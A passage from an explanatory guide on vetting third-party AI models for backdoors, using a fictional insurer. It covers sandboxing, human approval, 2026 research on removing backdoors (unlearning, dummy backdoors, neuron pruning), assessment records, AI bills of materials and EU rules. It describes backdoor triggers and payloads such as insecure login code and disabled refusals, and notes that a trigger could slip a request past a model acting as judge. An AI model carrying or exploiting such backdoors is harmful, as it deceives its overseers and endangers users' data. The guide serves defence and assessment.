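Microsoft's third limit is on outbound network traffic. If the sandbox can connect only to a few approved addresses, an attack like Lazarus can't download its longer script. The limit also makes stolen data harder to send out, but data can still leave through an approved service. Tarn should therefore treat a search tool as an outbound connection.

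The last limit is human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours, while reviewing the ten most dangerous would take 50 minutes. Someone approving hundreds of actions a day will soon stop reading them. Handing the approvals to a language model adds another risk. LevelBlue warns that a trigger could get a request past a model acting as judge. Tarn certainly shouldn't let the agent's own model approve its work.

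None of these limits stops a payload that looks like the agent's normal work, such as a security hole added to login code. However well Tarn has isolated the agent, it needs both a person and a code scanner to check edits to login code.

### Repairing the weights

Three backdoor removal methods from 2026 have produced good results, but all need access to the model's weights. They rely on similarities between backdoors, so removing one the assessor knows about may also remove an unknown one.

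In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning one known backdoor removes others. They used six models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors in four pairs. The payloads were switching to French or German, writing in a positive or negative tone, using only capitals or only lower case, and saying "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted in 1% of the passages. Normal text followed the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it.

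In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Unlearning "Bob" had almost no effect on the French backdoor. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress and still appeared nearly every time after the researchers had removed backdoors from the other three pairs. Further training on clean text didn't suppress the backdoors in this way, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect.

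To explain the pattern, they measured how far each removal moved the activity of every component k of the model. For removals i and j, the distance is

> Dᵢⱼ = sum over components of |shiftᵢ(k) − shiftⱼ(k)|

Removing one backdoor usually suppressed another when this distance was below a threshold. An assessor can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires that backdoor's trigger. The similar form of the triggers may also explain part of the effect, since a model could learn to ignore any group of three odd words.

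Tarn doesn't know of any backdoor in its coding agent, so it has nothing to unlearn. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, get round this by planting a backdoor of their own and then removing it. They first measured how a trigger t shifts a model's activations h:

> T(t) = average over prompts of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt)]

When two triggers switched off refusals, their shifts pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a writing style. The dummy backdoor therefore needs the same payload as the unknown one, but its trigger can differ. Planting and removing it took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

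The third method reduces the influence of the neurons that a backdoor uses. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for short strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then shrink the weights of the neurons whose activity changes most when those strings are present, about 0.1% of the total. They tested this on four attacks, including one that edits the model's weights directly.

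| Method | Payloads tested | Success rate before | Success rate after | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning one known backdoor | Language, tone, case, fixed sentences | Near 100% for the French backdoor in Llama | Near 0% after a related removal; fixed sentences stayed near 100% | At most one point on three tests, for the 8-billion-parameter models |
| Dummy backdoor | No refusals (figures shown), insults, wrong maths answers | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Little or none for Llama and Qwen; 10% to 13% for Mistral |
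| Pruning critical neurons | No refusals | 65% on average | 2.5% on average | About 3% on average |

The small loss in the first row covers only the removal. The training that planted the backdoors had already lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 74.7 to 70.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute that drop to the extra training on web text, not the backdoors themselves, but an assessor who planted backdoors this way could expect a similar loss.

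Simpler repairs did much worse. On a Llama model, Iwahana and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 69% to 88% of the time after compression to 4 bits, and 24% to 88% after fine-tuning on refusals. In Li and colleagues' tests, safety fine-tuning cut the average success rate to 3% or less on one Gemma and two Qwen models but left it above 50% on two Llama models. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning therefore look unreliable as repairs.

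### Can anyone tell whether a repair worked?

Without the trigger, Tarn can't measure how a repair affects the backdoor it fears, because the coding agent would behave equally well in tests before and after the repair.

A repair that removes a dummy backdoor may not remove the real one. In one experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, the dummy backdoor produced insults, while the real one, which was treated as unknown, switched off refusals. After the repair, the dummy's success rate fell from about 100% to 2% or less on all three models, but the real backdoor still succeeded 62%, 48% and 84% of the time.

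An assessor who doesn't know the original trigger can test a repair with substitutes. After pruning, the substitute triggers that Li and colleagues had found worked 2.9% of the time on average, and the attackers' original triggers 2.5%, so an assessor with only the substitutes would have reached roughly the right conclusion. However, the researchers kept only substitutes that worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a real assessor wouldn't know how well the original worked. All the backdoors also had the same payload.

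Tarn could test the repair by planting a second backdoor in a copy of the model and not targeting it in the repair. If the second backdoor survives, the repair is too narrow. If it disappears, the repair removes backdoors of that kind, but the model could still contain one that resists removal as the fixed sentences did.

None of the three studies tested insecure code, the payload Tarn fears most. An attacker may also be able to design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of a likely dummy. A repair changes the weights, so Tarn would have to test the model again. It takes little enough effort to be worth trying on a model that Tarn has to keep, but the restrictions should stay in place afterwards.

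### When to use something else

Rejecting a model doesn't require evidence against it. Tarn only has to find that an alternative costs less than the doubt. Let p be the extra chance per year of a serious loss if Tarn keeps the suspect model instead of using the alternative. Switching is worthwhile when

> p > (extra yearly cost of the alternative) / (size of the loss)

Suppose the stranger's checkpoint saves Tarn £15,000 a year in engineers' time compared with the original base model, and a breach through the login code would cost £1.5 million. The break-even point is a 1% chance of such a breach each year, so Tarn only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that, without estimating it exactly.

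The original base model is often the best substitute because the checkpoint was supposedly built from it, so Tarn was already trusting the base model's developer. Fine-tuning the base model in-house costs more, but Tarn can use examples from its own code. Switching to another supplier is an improvement only if that supplier discloses more about its training or allows deeper checks.

### Tarn's three decisions

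Tarn rejects the stranger's coding checkpoint, even though no check found a trigger, because the checks were weak against the payload Tarn fears and the base model is available. Tarn downloads the base model from its developer, fine-tunes it on Tarn's own code and runs it in a sandbox with no passwords and no general internet access. The base model could have a backdoor too, so a security engineer reviews every change to login or payment code.

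Tarn accepts the claims dataset with restrictions. It removes garage names and all rows from any suspicious contributor, then trains on the exact mixture it has tested. It also sends a random 5% of automatic payments to a human reviewer. If the reviewer always recognises a false claim, there's a 95% chance of catching a fraud ring within its first 59 claims, by which point Tarn would have lost at most £29,500. If the reviewer recognises only half of the false claims, reaching the same 95% chance takes about twice as many claims.

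A dummy backdoor is more promising here than in the coding agent, because Tarn controls the training and knows which payload it fears, a wrong "pay". In the closest match, a maths experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, the repair raised a Llama model's accuracy on questions with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, almost the same as on ordinary questions. But poisoned examples were far more common in that experiment than 250 in a million, so Tarn should treat the method as an extra precaution.

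The letter-writing model is acceptable for drafting. Tarn can't repair the model through an API, but it can block any letter that fails the automatic refund check and keep an employee in charge of sending the rest.

### What reopens a decision

Each approval applies to one model in one use. Tarn should look at it again after any of these events:

- **A new version.** This includes a compressed copy or a change to the chat template. Tarn repeats the file checks, the weight comparison and the behavioural tests.
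- **A new adapter.** The earlier results don't cover the new combination.
- **Wider permissions.** The model is the same, but the worst payload isn't, so Tarn starts again from the damage.
- **A newly published attack.** Microsoft published its findings on Lazarus on 10 November 2026, and Minnich and colleagues followed two days later with their warning about poisoned coding agents. A firm that approved a coding agent in October should ask whether its checks would have caught either kind of attack.
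- **An unexplained incident.** This could be a payment nobody can account for, or a blocked attempt by the sandbox to contact an unknown address.

### Finding a backdoor in a model already in use

Tarn should first disconnect the model so that it can't act, cancel every password and key it could reach, and switch to an earlier approved model or to people. To preserve the evidence, nobody should delete the model or try to retrain the only copy.

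Tarn should then save the exact weights, adapters, tokeniser, chat template and settings, with a hash of each file. It should also save the prompts, outputs and records of tool use. Many systems delete old logs automatically, so someone has to turn off deletion straight away. If the model runs on a provider's servers, Tarn should ask the provider to keep its records too.

Once Tarn has an isolated copy of the model, it can confirm the trigger and search the logs for it. Switching off the model doesn't remove any security holes the agent has already written into the software. If the logs don't go back far enough, Tarn has to review all the sensitive code the agent wrote.

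If Tarn knows the trigger, it could make the model unlearn the backdoor and measure the result. But replacing the model is safer, because whoever planted one backdoor may have planted another, and the second could survive the unlearning, as the fixed sentences did.

Tarn should tell the supplier, the platform that hosts the model, any customers who may have been harmed, and regulators where the law requires it. Other firms may be running the same checkpoint or something built from it, and they can use a hash to check whether they have the same file. It's better to share the trigger privately at first, because anyone who learns it could use it against firms that haven't yet switched the model off. If the supplier may be the attacker, Tarn should contact the platform first.

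## The written record an assessment should leave

A good record lets other people act on an assessment without asking the person who did it, who may have left the company. If Tarn has to disconnect its coding agent in a hurry, for example, someone will need to know which files were running, what the agent could access and which earlier version is safe to go back to. The assessor knew all this when Tarn approved the model.

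### Who reads the record

| Reader | What they should be able to do with it |
|---|---|
| The person accepting the risk | Understand the worst plausible loss in a few minutes, and refuse to sign |
| An auditor | Trace each conclusion to a stored result, and rerun a check |
| An incident responder | Confirm that the running files are the approved ones, cut off everything the model can reach and restore an earlier version |
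| The next assessor | Repeat the tests on a new version, and see what nobody has tested yet |

The record should start with a summary of a page or two, because a manager won't read 600 test transcripts before signing. An auditor will need those transcripts, so the raw results should go in an appendix. Fewer people should have access to the appendix, because an attacker who knew which triggers Tarn had searched for could choose a different one.

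### What to write down

The record starts with the exact identity of the item. For a downloaded model, it includes a hash of every file, including the tokeniser, chat template and any adapter, plus the compression method and the hardware. Tarn can't hash the files of a model behind an API, so it should record the provider, the dated model name, the settings and the model's replies to its monitoring prompts on the day of the tests.

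The record should next cover provenance. The assessor should mark each fact as checked, stated by the supplier or unknown, and never leave a blank. A blank could mean that the supplier refused to answer, that nobody knows or that the assessor forgot to ask. The difference between "checked" and "stated" matters because suppliers' claims are often impossible to verify. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on automatically generating parts lists for AI, points out that most mainstream training platforms don't keep the records an outsider would need to confirm how a model was trained.

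The assessor should write out the threat scenarios in full sentences, then state exactly what they had access to. A reader can then judge whether the checks could have found the backdoor Tarn was worried about.

For each check, the record should include the tool and its version, the settings, the date, who ran it and the raw result. The settings can change the outcome. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, uses one scoring formula for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so an auditor who doesn't know which one Tarn used can't repeat the scan. For tests that involve chance, the assessor should save the prompts, the random seed and the outputs. An API may never give the same answers again, so the saved outputs could be the only evidence.

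The next assessor needs the list of checks that weren't done more than almost anything else in the record, though assessors may be tempted to leave it out because it makes their work look incomplete. The next assessor also needs the reason for each omission, because the remedy depends on it. If Tarn skipped a check because it lacked access, it can ask the supplier for more. If it skipped one because of cost, a manager can decide to pay. If no suitable method exists, Tarn can only restrict how the model is used.

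The record should keep the judgement separate from the results and include the full reasoning behind it. If a new paper shows that a scanner is much weaker than everyone thought, Tarn can then use the old results to revise its conclusion without running anything again.

The record should name the person responsible for each restriction and describe how it was tested. A statement that "the agent runs in a sandbox" only describes a plan, so someone should try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox and record the result.

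Finally, one named person accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the checks and restrictions. This person should have the authority to stop the project and should answer for any resulting loss. The assessor is a poor choice because they would be approving their own work, and "the security team" is worse because no individual would be responsible. The record ends with a review date and the events that would trigger an earlier review.

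### Writing a result that people can use

The least useful sentence in an assessment is probably this one:

> No backdoors found.

It would be true of a model that nobody had tested. Tarn could write this instead, with invented figures:

> On 24 November 2026, Tarn ran build 1.2 of its leaked-text scanner on the 4-bit copy, using both scoring formulas, and found no string that made the model write less secure code. In a trial on copies of this model, the scanner caught 13 of 20 planted insecure-code backdoors with fixed triggers of 2 to 8 tokens and flagged none of 12 clean copies. Tarn did not test the scanner on triggers based on meaning, date or context.

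The person accepting the risk can see that the scanner missed about a third of the backdoors it was supposed to find. An auditor may object that 12 clean copies are too few, since the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. If someone later finds a date trigger in models from the same developer, an incident responder can see straight away that this scan gives no reassurance.

"Risk: low" has a similar problem. It could mean that a backdoor is unlikely or that it wouldn't do much damage, and a manager might pay for different precautions in each case.

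### Tarn's record for its coding model

Tarn rejected the stranger's checkpoint and instead fine-tuned the original base model in-house. The table is a short record for the model Tarn approved. The names and figures are invented, as is the base model, Hazel-14B.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | TarnCode 1.0, which Tarn fine-tuned from Hazel-14B and compressed to 4 bits. Eleven files, hashes in the appendix. Runs on one NVIDIA server. |
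| Provenance | Checked: Tarn downloaded the base from its developer's account, and the signature is valid. Checked: the fine-tuning data is 38,000 of Tarn's own code changes. Stated by the developer: the base learned from "public text and code". Unknown: who wrote the developer's fine-tuning examples. |
| Threat scenario | Someone who poisoned the base's training data makes the agent add a security hole to login code under an unknown condition, so that outsiders can read customer records. |
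| Access | All weights of the base and of TarnCode. No training data for the base. |
| File check, 23 November | Every base file matches the developer's signed list. No custom code. An engineer read the whole chat template. |
| Weight comparison, 23 November | In each layer, the ten most-changed neurons account for at most 1.1% of the change from the base. In five other models that Tarn fine-tuned from it, the highest values were 0.6% to 1.4%. |
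| Trigger scan, 24 November | Nothing found. The scanner caught 13 of 20 planted backdoors in Tarn's trial. |
| Paired test, 25 November | 600 login tasks, each run with the year given as 2026 and as 2027. Only the 2027 code was insecure in 14 pairs, and only the 2026 code in 11 (z = 0.6). |
| Not done | BAIT, because insecure code has no fixed wording. Activation matching, because Tarn has no clean model to compare with the base. Tests on engineers' Macs, because of time. |
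| Judgement | Nobody seems to have implanted a few neurons after the base's release. A short fixed trigger is less likely than before the scan. The checks are weak against triggers based on meaning or context. |
| Restrictions | A sandbox with no passwords and no outside connections. A security engineer reviews every change to login or payment code. No use on Macs. On 27 November, all 50 attempts to reach an outside address from the sandbox failed. |
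| Residual risk | A security hole gets past the review. In a trial, the engineer and a code scanner caught 34 of 40 planted flaws. Possible loss: £1.5 million. Ruth Garside, chief technology officer, accepted this risk on 1 December 2026. |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or sooner after a new version, wider permissions, a newly published attack or an unexplained incident. |

In the threat scenario, the poison is in the base model's own training data. The first two checks could not detect it there, so their reassuring results don't rule it out. Only the scan and the paired test could have detected it, and the paired test tried only one possible trigger, the year.

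Garside is therefore relying mostly on the review of login code, which missed 6 of 40 planted flaws. If she thinks that is too many, she can ask for a second reviewer before signing, though that reviewer may miss some of the same flaws.

A gap in testing can become a restriction on use. For example, Tarn didn't have time to test the model on Macs, and a backdoor can depend on the processor, so the record includes a ban on running the model on Macs until somebody has tested it there.

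The rejected checkpoint should have a record too, even if it is only half a page with the hashes and the reasons for the decision. Otherwise another team might find the same model later and download it again. The record should also make clear that no check found a trigger, because Tarn has no grounds to accuse the person who uploaded the model.

### Model cards, datasheets and AI bills of materials

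Tarn can get some of this information from documents that suppliers already publish. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limitations. A datasheet describes a dataset's origin, collection and labelling. Suppliers usually write these documents about their own products, so Tarn should record the contents as the supplier's statements. An attacker who uploads a copy of a popular model can also copy its model card.

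An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began as ways of listing ordinary software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary software lists are not enough for AI because models go through repeated rounds of pre-training, fine-tuning and redeployment, which makes their origins hard to trace.

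CycloneDX handles this with a "pedigree" field. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example entry for a text-to-speech model, which names its base model and links to the base's model card and an account of how the base was built. If someone finds a backdoor in Hazel-14B, Tarn could search its bills of materials for every model that lists Hazel as an ancestor. The search could take seconds, but only if Tarn's engineers have filled in the field every time.

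CycloneDX can also record some of the assessment itself. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, adopted in December 2025, and covers claims, attestations and supporting evidence. Tarn could therefore attach its trigger scan as evidence for a claim about the model and use the "reasoning" field to explain why the scan supports the claim. SPDX 3.0 also has fields for AI, including a model's training and limitations.

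However, a format can provide a place to attach evidence without requiring it. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of security evidence, field by field, with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. Neither format had explicit fields for evidence such as the rules for loading a model's files safely or the results of tests on the running model, and the list's overlap with CycloneDX was minimal. A supplier could therefore complete every field in good faith without mentioning whether anyone had looked for a backdoor.

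The most detailed official list has similar gaps. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, agreed by the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries. The list's 50 elements, in seven groups, include the model's hash and predecessors, the origin of each dataset, the methods behind any synthetic data, and the security controls in place. Anyone writing a bill of materials without access to the model's files should enter the hash as "unknown". Writers should also sign the bill of materials and give their own name separately from the model producer's, which helps readers tell a supplier's description from an outsider's.

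The G7 list has an element for "security metrics", such as a model's resistance to manipulation, where a scanner's results could go. It has no element for who ran the tests, which checks were not run, or who accepted the remaining risk. The agencies considered an element for how much a system can decide on its own, and noted that it could help people judge the impact of a compromise. They left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. This is a serious omission for backdoors, because the damage depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do.

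None of these formats has a dedicated field for the kinds of trigger that a scan can detect. Tarn's best option is to keep its own record and link it to the bill of materials, with a hash to show that the record hasn't been changed. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that these lists should also include a system's configuration and the environment it runs in. That information is essential for a model whose backdoor might appear only after compression or on one type of processor.

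Many suppliers won't have a bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* reports that adoption is low because many developers don't know about these documents, the tools are immature, and someone has to update the lists by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell buyers to require a bill of materials. If a supplier can't provide one, Tarn can start its own and mark most of the entries "unknown".

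### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers data poisoning and backdoors mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe a test or a minimum detection rate, so each provider has to justify its own choice of checks.

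The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file for a high-risk system to explain how the provider used or modified pre-trained systems from third parties. The file must also include the origin of the training data, the methods for cleaning it, the cybersecurity measures, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This is the closest the Act comes to the record described here. Signing a test report makes someone responsible for the test, but the signature doesn't by itself show who accepted the remaining risk.

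The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies it covers. A provider could use this duty to ask for the results of poisoning checks, or for access to run its own.

The exemption for people who publish components under a free and open-source licence doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company that built a high-risk system on an anonymous uploader's general-purpose model would therefore seem to need a written agreement with someone it can't identify. That would be a good reason to choose another model, even if the scans found no problems.

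The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, affect far more buyers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. *Annex XII* lists the minimum, including the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. The annex doesn't mention poisoning or backdoor tests, so Tarn would still have to ask the provider of its letter-writing model about them in the contract.

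Providers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but they must still publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The developer of a model like Hazel-14B might therefore not have to give Tarn anything beyond the public summary.

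*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national arrangements weren't ready.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against poisoning (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices |
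| Written supplier agreements (Article 25) | The same providers and their suppliers | The same dates |
| Information for companies that build on a model (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |

High-risk systems already in use on the new dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The same regulation made breaches of the supplier-agreement duty punishable by fines. It also provides that a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

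The duties in Article 53 already apply to newer models. Companies that build on these models can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a model provider they believe has broken the rules.

Tarn would come under the Act only if it put these systems on the EU market or used their output there. Even then, the insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Sorting small motor claims, drafting letters and writing code probably don't count as high-risk, so Article 15 is unlikely to require Tarn to check any of its three purchases for backdoors, even though one of them could expose every customer's records.

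### NIST, the UK code and the ETSI standard

Companies outside the Act's high-risk rules can still use voluntary guidance, such as NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, to decide what to document. Under its "Govern" heading, organisations should have policies for third-party software and data, and a plan for what to do if a high-risk third-party system fails. Under "Map", they should document the risks of each component and the controls on it. Under "Manage", they should keep monitoring what they get from third parties, including pre-trained models. The framework can help organisations assign responsibilities, but it's too general to specify which backdoor test an assessor should run.

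The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, says that a developer or operator who chooses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice in writing, assess its risks and put controls in place. Developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. They should also record where they got any public training data, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. With that record, a company could find out which of its models were trained on data from a website that later turned out to be poisoned.

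The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. It has 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track across a system's life (ETSI, 2025). A full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

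Tarn can make this standard a condition of its next contract with the letter-writing provider, which would be easier than negotiating dozens of security terms. It should still ask separately for the results of any poisoning checks. A certificate of compliance would cover the provider's general security practices, and Garside couldn't tell from it how thoroughly anyone had looked for a backdoor in the model that writes Tarn's letters.
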